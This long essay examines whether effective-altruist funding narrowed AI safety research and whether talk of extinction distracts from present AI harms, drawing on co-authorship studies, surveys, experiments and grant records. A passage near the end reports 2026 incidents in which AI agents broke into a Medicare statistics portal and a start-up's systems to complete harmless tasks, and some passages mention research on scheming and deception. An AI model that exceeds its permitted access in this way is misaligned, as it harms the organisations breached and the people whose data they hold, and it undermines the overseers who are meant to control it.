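Published safety research, whether defined broadly or strictly, is rarely explicitly about extinction or similar catastrophes, but concern about them may still motivate it. For example, a researcher may study interpretability because they fear a deceptive superintelligence, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would often miss this.

These counts are good evidence that AI safety research isn't all about extinction, but weak evidence against criticism of the donors. Much of the work effective altruist donors support appears in forum posts and non-profits' own reports. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review left out forums and most preprints, and its search closed in November 2023, before most of the recent growth. By Silva and Oduro's count, the ten conferences accepted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. A fairer test would apply one classification to a donor's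 grants and to safety research the donor didn't fund, then compare the two.

### Two groups that seldom write together

Safety researchers could cover many topics and still talk mostly to one another. For *Mind the Gap!*, their December 2025 study of co-authorship, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. They labelled a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only one list, and as mixed if it matched both. Just under a tenth of the papers left after filtering were mixed. They then labelled each author based on that author's papers.

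They reported that 83 percent of all ties were inside one camp. Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 74 percent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68 percent. These three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation allowed for only two kinds of author, which suggests that it either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. Mixed authors make up about half of the network and are the most likely to connect the camps. Even so, if the two groups had paired at random, only about half of the ties would have been inside a camp, so the separation is real and needs explaining.

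Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, fewer than 50 people, were on 58 percent of those chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, that figure fell only to 53 percent. They describe the link between the fields as very fragile, but a few people with many co-authors hold most of the network together regardless of the labels. The distance between researchers is stronger evidence of a divide. Only 17 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels made no difference.

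AI ethics and AI safety have even less contact in their papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model grade 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two. They classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety, and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. Only 59 papers both engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. Another 32 papers, 26 of them from ethics, rejected the other field's perspective.

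Researchers in the two fields can be "disengaged" without refusing to talk to each other, since a paper on corrupted images has no obvious reason to discuss the rights of data workers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find problems that both fields were working on separately. For instance, researchers in each complain that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are supposed to. A filter against toxic language can also make a model more biased against marginalised groups, so someone who studies only one of these problems could make the other worse.

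None of this shows that donors caused the split. Researchers usually write with people from their own laboratory or with similar training, and specialists in reinforcement learning seldom share a supervisor with sociologists of technology. Ethics researchers, who mostly depend on other sources of money, ignored the other field in their papers more often than safety researchers did. Roytburg and Miller list separate funding, conferences and departments among the things that keep the camps apart, but they didn't measure funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that money may be a primary cause of the open hostility, but they didn't test this.

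Researchers could test whether effective altruist money makes people in AI safety insular by comparing those who work on similar problems but have different funders. If it does, people who receive that money should coauthor papers with ethics researchers less often than those on government or university money. The gap should also appear or grow after the first grant. Otherwise, donors may have chosen people who already rarely worked with ethics researchers.

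### Why so few studies involve people

The evidence of narrowness is much stronger for methods than for topics. Silva and Oduro recorded how each paper in *Whose Safety?* gathered its evidence. Papers that use several methods are counted in more than one row below.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
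| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers why work with human participants is so rare. They surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, including computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and governance specialists. In every discipline they could analyse, respondents thought research with people would be more useful than their current use of it suggested.

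Respondents named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money and suitable participants. A team can build and publish a benchmark in a few months, but a study of people also needs ethics approval and participants who are who they claim to be. One interviewee had to recruit several times because scammers kept signing up.

Research with human participants can cost far more than computational research. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had fully planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, using methods from neuroscience, but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. For the same money, a funder could get 300 computational papers. But this compares a cheap example with an unusually expensive one, and the lower figure presumably leaves out salaries. A simple online survey would cost far less.

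Money is only part of the explanation. Technical researchers saw less advantage in human studies than social scientists did, and they collaborated across disciplines less than anyone else. One doctoral student's adviser wanted only to improve benchmark scores and reach AGI, so the student planned to include other work while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee feared that her colleagues would stop taking her seriously as a theorist and assume she studied people because she was a woman. These pressures come from computer science departments and would probably exist without effective altruism.

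Bo and colleagues hold funders partly responsible, arguing that grant calls written in technical terms discourage people from proposing other kinds of research. Their examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, so the preference for technical work isn't limited to effective altruist donors. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had the impression that there was promising movement towards including social research. But even if calls become broader, reviewers may still favour the kinds of research they know.

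Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. The people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human studies, so researchers in the wider field may be more reluctant than they were.

Some of the reluctance is reasonable. Interviewees from several disciplines complained of badly designed trials, a company may replace a model before a trial of it ends, and nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. But much of the argument about catastrophic risk depends on how people behave, such as whether a supervisor would notice an AI system deceiving them. Some safety researchers already run "uplift" trials, which compare what people can do with and without help from AI.

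Bo and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without such studies. Researchers spent years building tools that explain an AI system's decisions, assuming the explanations would help people use the system well. When others tested that assumption on people, they found that explanations could lead users to trust the system too much and make worse decisions.

### Outside the universities

Transformer's essay on insularity criticizes where AI safety researchers publish, arguing that they left academia to escape its faults but also gave up its checks. The essay presents their reasons for leaving fairly. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time for someone who expects AGI within a few years. Peer reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews.

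Posting on LessWrong avoids both problems, but a forum's members choose who gets a say. To join the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective offshoot, a newcomer must first earn the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write papers for those places, and that they were too busy and didn't want to. The first reason is the most worrying, because outsiders are the most likely to notice an assumption that everyone in the group shares.

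Transformer's main example of the downside is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed it on enthusiasm among Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who have studied language models for longer complain that newcomers ignore the existing literature and then rediscover its methods.

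Concentrating research on one approach is risky because nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose, for illustration, that ten approaches each have an independent one-in-ten chance of success, and that one team is enough to find out whether an approach works. If ten teams each take a different approach, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 10 percent if they all take the same one. Crowding makes sense only if one approach is much more promising than the others or needs many teams.

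Hendrycks comes closer than most critics to saying that donors narrowed the choice of topics. But grantmakers can't have done it alone. Silva and Oduro counted 761 interpretability papers at ordinary academic conferences, and universities and companies have their own reasons to study the subject. Large organisations can also change course. Google DeepMind announced a partial retreat from mechanistic interpretability the same week Transformer published its essay.

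Groupthink can affect how researchers read their results as well as what they study. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming with the ape-language experiments of about fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior. A small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers on scheming, and its members had already argued that AGI might come soon. The critics want stricter evidence because they take the danger seriously.

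Researchers who leave universities for companies face a different problem. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Philanthropists didn't create that pressure, and they fund some of the few places where researchers can escape it. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so in this case it was funding a publication that criticised the network Coefficient finances.

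The field is also much less separate from academia than it was. Silva and Oduro found 1,282 peer-reviewed safety papers at established conferences in 2025, compared with 34 in 2020. Students now compete to work on the subject, and computer scientists who once thought it a fringe concern supervise them. The complaint is still fair for ideas that circulate only on forums, which may influence grantmakers more than conference papers do.

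### Disagreement inside the field

People in AI safety often reply that they disagree with one another about nearly everything. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, found more disagreement than outsiders might expect. Seven of them broadly accepted the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions.

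They also disagreed about methods. Evan Hubinger thought interpretability was the only way to rule out deception by a model, whereas Ajeya Cotra wanted more effort put into testing models from the outside, because that work was already making progress and time might be short. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract theory. Hubinger defended the early theorists, saying they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He agreed that the best work had since become empirical, and *Whose Safety?* suggests most researchers reached the same conclusion.

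The interviews are good evidence that people in AI safety don't all follow one plan. They also support some of the critics' case, since eight of the 17 interviewees called the field too insular and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders. Because everyone in the sample took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, they disagreed about how a catastrophe might happen and how to prevent it, not about whether the whole subject deserved less money.

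### The case for specialising

A field can also be narrow on purpose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by saying that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They set out to write one, and admitted that this meant neglecting many other safety and social issues. If hardly anyone is studying a danger, a small group adds more by studying only that danger than by joining a larger field, so its neglect of other problems is not in itself a fault.

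The comparison works less well if the small group uses a name that covers everything. A charity for a rare disease doesn't call itself "medicine", so a politician who consults it knows what has been left out, but one who consults experts on "AI safety" may not know. This is one reason Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label. Whether this attention comes at the expense of people AI already harms is a separate question.

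A donor who chose AI safety because it was neglected has the same reason to look for neglected topics within it. Silva and Oduro counted 761 papers on interpretability and 14 on scheming. If the two topics mattered equally and conference papers measured effort well, then by 80,000 Hours' rule of thumb another paper on scheming would be worth about 54 more on interpretability. The true ratio is surely smaller, because much of the work on scheming is published elsewhere and interpretability might help detect scheming.

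## Does attention to future catastrophe come at the expense of present harms?

Many critics of AI safety say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. This claim implies that discrimination, surveillance and exploited workers would get more attention if people talked less about extinction.

Growing interest in extinction doesn't by itself show that present harms are losing attention they would otherwise get. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 120 of them about present harms. The share about present harms falls from 60 to 40 percent, but the number doubles. To know whether extinction stories crowded out articles about present harms, one would need to know how many of those articles the paper would otherwise have run. Extinction stories crowded some out if the number is 150, but probably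 led to more of them if it is 80.

The charge also covers several kinds of loss, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

| What present-day harms might lose | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about bias or job losses than similar people who didn't |
| Money | Donors who would have paid for work on present-day harms pay for work on catastrophes instead |
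| Researchers' time | People who would have studied present-day harms study catastrophes instead |
| Political priority | Legislators drop, weaken or postpone measures on present-day harms to deal with catastrophes |

### The critics' case

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published the open letter that Musk signed. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named after their paper on language models, over which Gebru lost her job. They supported some of the letter's proposals, including one they had made themselves in 2021, for watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media.

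But they thought that warnings about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter addressed none of the harm already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The criticism is a little unfair, since watermarks are a response to synthetic media. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold companies responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

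Hinton's remark about Gebru came a few weeks later, when he left Google to warn the public about AI. Gebru recalled that he had called her concerns minuscule. Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* quotes a milder phrase, that her concerns weren't as "existentially serious" as his own. That is almost self-evident to anyone who thinks AI might take over from humanity, but Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, didn't accept it. She replied that the harms are existential for the people who suffer them, and that Hinton could overlook this because they didn't threaten him.

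Whittaker also complained that she never saw Hinton at the rallies when she organised Google staff against a military drone contract. She says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to leave. Fortune (2023) reported a similar complaint from Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, who was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out after Gebru's departure. Whittaker pointed out that women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, had generally given the earliest and most specific warnings, but that people seemed to believe a warning only when it came from the "godfather" of the field. This is a fair complaint about Hinton and the press, but it doesn't show that anyone stopped caring about biased software because of him.

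Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue in AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 position paper that longtermist arithmetic makes conflict between work on present and future risks unavoidable. In that arithmetic, human rights can count only as one more quantity, which the number of future people outweighs. On many moral views, though, a right is a limit on what anyone may do to a person, and benefits to other people can't make up for violating it. The two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but Loi and colleagues think this breaks down in practice because "one framework is designed to override the other".

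The critics are right about strong longtermism, at least in its simplest form, but less right about the donors. Well over half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending went to causes other than AI, including malaria. A funder that let the far future override everything would hardly spend its money that way. And many people in AI safety don't rely on arguments about the far future at all.

Loi and colleagues also think extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies. They argue that the companies will keep their profits if AI remains controllable, and that profits won't matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the companies can look responsible by funding safety research. This may describe some companies' behaviour, but the pause letter, which was also about extinction, called for them to stop training their next models for six months. The paper's evidence that companies neglect present-day harms is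 also thin. Loi and colleagues looked at OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements in late August 2025 and found fewer research openings on societal impacts than on more speculative dangers.

Most critics assert that distraction happens but don't explain how. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is an exception. It argues that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. A few prominent warnings can therefore pull a whole society's attention in one direction, even if those who give them also say that other risks matter. The essay raises concerns about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as the harms AI already causes.

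### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

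One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant wouldn't affect the answers.

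Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years. "Impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about the two separately in the second experiment and used all three measures in the third.

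The extinction headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance, so the last column shows which ones remained significant after a correction for this.

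| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | No, but very nearly |
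| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction from what critics would predict, although most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the impact rating, which narrowly missed significance. The drop didn't recur in the third experiment, so it could be a fluke, or it could come from the British participants, who weren't in that experiment. Even if it is real, the simple average of the two impact results is a fall of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

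People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. Participants in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe.

So a few frightening headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses, at least not immediately, though a year of them might. The ratings also didn't force participants to choose between risks, since someone who gave extinction a nine could give discrimination a nine as well. The first two experiments included tasks that came closer to forcing a choice, such as ranking the risks, but the main published results are the ratings.

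### Why readers can't stand in for institutions

A foundation can't give the same dollar to two organisations, and a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. If a committee has ten days for AI hearings and gives six to catastrophic risk, only four are left for discrimination, even if the public is as worried about discrimination as before. Conversely, voters might lose interest in discrimination while a bill against it continues through the committee.

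Public opinion influences politicians, so Hoes and Gilardi's result makes one route to distraction less likely. But legislators also listen to lobbyists, expert advisers and company executives, none of whom were in the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

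Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety camp, tried to answer the institutional question in 2023. He used five kinds of evidence to examine what happened after that spring, when the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and a statement on extinction signed by many AI leaders put catastrophic AI risk in the news.

The first was policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more speculative dangers, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence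 for the critics. The organisers said that countries could handle present-day harms through their own laws and international processes already under way.

Grunewald also examined Google searches from January 2022 onwards. Interest in algorithmic bias, and in most of the ethics researchers and organisations he tracked, was at least as high after the wave of extinction coverage as before. He then estimated how searches about extinction affected other searches, holding general interest in AI constant. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, seemed to rise with interest in extinction. Searches for "AI ethics" seemed to fall slightly, and those for "copyright" seemed to fall more, though most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI. The estimates are valid only if nothing else drove both kinds of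 search at once, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic.

Several prominent ethics researchers gained Twitter followers faster during those months than before, and their organisations were still getting grants. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It also gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. Grunewald also asked whether concern about climate change had distracted people from older environmental problems such as air pollution, and didn't reach a firm answer.

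This evidence makes a collapse in support for work on present-day harms very unlikely, but it can't rule out that support grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, which is what the critics need to show. The period was only about eight months long, and a foundation can take longer than that to change its priorities. More recent giving also suggests that support didn't collapse, since the ten foundations behind Humanity AI pledged their $500 million two years later. But there is no way to know whether they would have pledged more without the headlines about extinction.

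*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into premises and judges it "largely unsupported". The paper relies partly on Grunewald's findings, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence for them.

Whether funding for AI safety takes money from work on present harms depends largely on the donor. Coefficient Giving could have supported AI ethics instead of AI safety, but effective altruists had mostly compared AI risk with global health, farm animals and pandemics. If it had never taken up AI, most of its AI money would probably have gone to those causes. If anyone lost out, it was more likely children at risk of malaria than workers rejected by a hiring algorithm. The AI ethics community would have a stronger case against a foundation that once funded its work and then switched to catastrophic risks. Grunewald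 didn't find one, though he looked mainly at two foundations.

There is less evidence about how researchers spend their time. Conference papers on safety have multiplied, but the people writing them might otherwise have worked on making models faster rather than on present harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to pick the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), centralised power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so these preferences are mild. The results suggest that experts still have varied concerns and are not mainly focused on extinction, although a question about the next five years favours nearer dangers.

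Some politicians agree with the distraction argument. A committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and mustn't distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee didn't rule out a catastrophe. An essay in Scientific American argued that American politicians, by contrast, were being distracted, claiming that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". It cited the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to Biden in the summer of 2023, which it called toothless. But a weak commitment isn't necessarily a sign of distraction, since the companies might have offered an equally weak one on discrimination.

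Some people in AI safety have long had the opposite fear from the critics, that if they campaigned on jobs or surveillance, legislators would deal with those issues and drop extinction risk. They have some reason to worry, since Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

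### Do the two concerns help each other?

Many people in AI safety deny that there is a trade-off. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the dispute with news about the police. Newspapers have no monthly quota of police stories, so articles about incompetent officers don't use up the space for articles about corrupt ones. If anything, interest in one makes editors want more of the other, and the articles they drop are about unrelated subjects, such as house prices. The analogy describes newspapers well, but it applies less well to a committee that deals only with technology, because the committee has no unrelated subjects to drop.

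Another reply is that the two sides need many of the same rules. An essay in Time recommends independent audits of AI companies. Such audits have already exposed bias in face recognition and could also catch systems that evade human control. The essay also calls for meaningful human oversight of critical decisions and a standards body that checks systems before and after release. Liability could similarly address both concerns, because a company that has to pay for the damage its products do has a reason to fix a discriminatory hiring tool and to stop an agent from breaking into other people's computers.

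People concerned with present harms and people concerned with future catastrophe don't always want the same policies. Many researchers in the first group want companies to release their models openly, so that outsiders can inspect them and no single company controls them. Somebody who fears that terrorists will use a model to design a virus may oppose releasing it openly.

Some people in AI safety would defend focusing on future catastrophe even if it drew attention away from present harms. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls this bad risk management. The worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention, so anyone who dismisses extinction needs to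 show that its probability is extremely low, and pointing to other problems doesn't show that. If the danger is real and society ignores it, the people killed will include those whom AI already harms.

This reply is in some tension with the claim that there is no trade-off. If attention to extinction takes nothing away from present harms, nobody has to say how likely extinction is to justify it. If it does take something away, that probability matters more than anything else. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should accept a year's delay to some bills on present-day harms, while someone who puts it at one in a billion should object to losing a single hearing. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was drawing attention away from this disagreement over how likely extinction is. He was probably right about most of the people involved, who would stop arguing about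 hearings if they agreed about the danger.

Present harms can also make future catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing systems could raise the risk of catastrophe from other sources, without anyone building a superintelligence. Loi and colleagues describe one such path, in which human rights violations erode democracy and weakened democracies fail to cooperate, leaving them unable to deal with existential threats. They think longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than a misaligned AI. Even a strict longtermist could accept this as a reason to care about rights, though on this view the victims matter mainly because of what their mistreatment might lead to.

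### Who is responsible?

Even if the critics are wrong about attention and money, they would still object to how people in AI safety describe the problem. Gebru and colleagues argue that talk of digital minds "misattributes agency" and that the builders should be held accountable. If the danger is that AI might escape human control, everyone shares the problem and the companies are experts who can help solve it, but if the danger is that a company releases a harmful product, that company may be to blame. Whittaker told Fast Company that the ghost stories about AI hide the fact that a handful of corporations decide what these systems do and whom they serve.

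Gebru gave two examples in the conversation published by Truthdig. When OpenAI announced a large team to align superintelligence, Kenyan workers had been filtering ChatGPT's outputs. One said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. OpenAI had also offered a tool for detecting AI-written text, then quietly withdrew it. People were using detectors like this to accuse students of cheating, and one falsely accused student wrote to Gebru's institute. In her view, exaggerated claims about what AI can do led people to trust the tools.

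Events in 2026 made it harder to separate present harms from future catastrophe. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

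OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was extremely concerned and that the company had taken too long. The government set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

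The July break-in at Hugging Face was similar. An agent being tested got onto the open web and hacked the start-up without being told to.

Safety researchers had for years described cases in which an AI system is given a harmless task and breaks a rule because doing so helps with the task. In 2023, critics could reasonably call this speculation. By September 2026, a company and a government agency had each had to deal with a break-in of this kind. Neither was close to a takeover, and the known damage in Australia was modest. But both are evidence that real systems go outside their limits to complete a task, which is one step in the catastrophe scenario.

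The critics' point about responsibility also largely holds for these incidents. The Science Media Centre's headline, *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*, presents the agent as the culprit. But someone at OpenAI decided to run an agent without the usual safeguards, and someone decided how and when to tell the Australian government. Australians can't fine a language model or question it in parliament. However, an account that mentions only the company would leave out the most worrying fact, that the instruction was innocent. Punishing OpenAI might make it more careful, but its engineers would still need to know how to build an agent that stops when it is denied access.

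### Proposals for cooperation

Rules on reporting such incidents are an obvious place for the two communities to work together. A deadline for notifying victims would have helped Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, whether one sees the break-in as corporate negligence or as an early loss of control. The deadline would also help people wrongly denied a benefit by a faulty AI system, if the rules covered such errors. The communities might disagree about which errors to include, but that disagreement is smaller than the one about extinction.

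AI safety and AI ethics work on some of the same problems, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found many topics that only one field studies. Terms for catastrophic risk and hidden "backdoor" attacks appear only in safety papers, while effects on labour and the environment are much more prominent in ethics papers. Almost all work on reverse-engineering models is on the safety side, and so is machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular material from a trained model. An artist whose paintings were used for training without her consent might have more use for unlearning than most safety researchers do.

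AlgorithmWatch's candidate for a shared method is a set of tools it is developing to assess how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights. Loi and colleagues say they are open to borrowing quantitative and forecasting techniques, as long as justice and autonomy still get due weight. They doubt that real dialogue is possible while longtermists insist on their expected-value framework. That seems too pessimistic. People can agree on how to audit a chatbot while disagreeing about how much the far future matters, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots coauthors endorsed a letter's call for watermarking even though they disliked the rest of the letter.

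A deal between the two communities could still overlook people who belong to neither. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the language of utopia and doom nor the usual focus on immediate harms captures what AI could do in the Global South. It mentions the misinformation wars Kenya went through before today's language models existed.

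The most ambitious proposal, reported by Transformer, comes from campaigners who want AI safety to join a political coalition with people worried about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. They are partly looking for more supporters, since a march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all of them white and most of them men. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks jobs and surveillance are symptoms of an underlying problem, which is that unaccountable billionaires are gaining enormous power. Gebru and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

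The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the coalition would eventually abandon its focus on extinction risk, because a pause on building data centres excites crowds more than a rule about superintelligence. He also worries that a badly run popular movement would cost AI safety its expert credibility. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. The coalition could reduce the risk Leicht describes by agreeing on a few specific demands that all its members need, such as independent audits and prompt incident reports, before it starts drawing crowds.

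## Did effective altruist money speed up the race to build powerful AI?

Gebru's most serious charge is that effective altruists helped build what they were warning about, and some people in AI safety partly agree. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, the company whose agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster AI progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare.

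Public records show most of who paid whom, but what would have happened without the money or the recruits is always partly a guess.

### Warnings that attracted builders

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing a critic, but Gebru gives a similar account of the two companies.

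Very little effective altruist money went into founding DeepMind or OpenAI. DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, the year before the movement chose its name, and OpenAI's first backers in 2015 were mostly technology investors. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had spread the idea that AGI was possible, enormously important and dangerous in the wrong hands. Some people who heard this decided to build AGI before anyone else could, though others concluded that nobody should build it.

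Most of the technical advances came from elsewhere. Hinton's group in Toronto set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Gebru told Truthdig that the field had seen a "merger" between deep learning researchers, who mostly didn't share these ideologies, and the people at DeepMind and OpenAI who did. Google would have had reasons to build language models anyway, but it might have been slower to turn them into products without OpenAI as a rival, so the warnings plausibly sped up the race.

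### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's staff explained their reasoning for the OpenAI grant in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), largely because the grant was so big and unusual. OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures lists the same terms. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

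OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, although its staff knew that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. They said the partnership with OpenAI justified the grant. They thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and they wanted to help shape its approach to safety.

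Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing this was right, but it didn't make anyone's judgement more independent.

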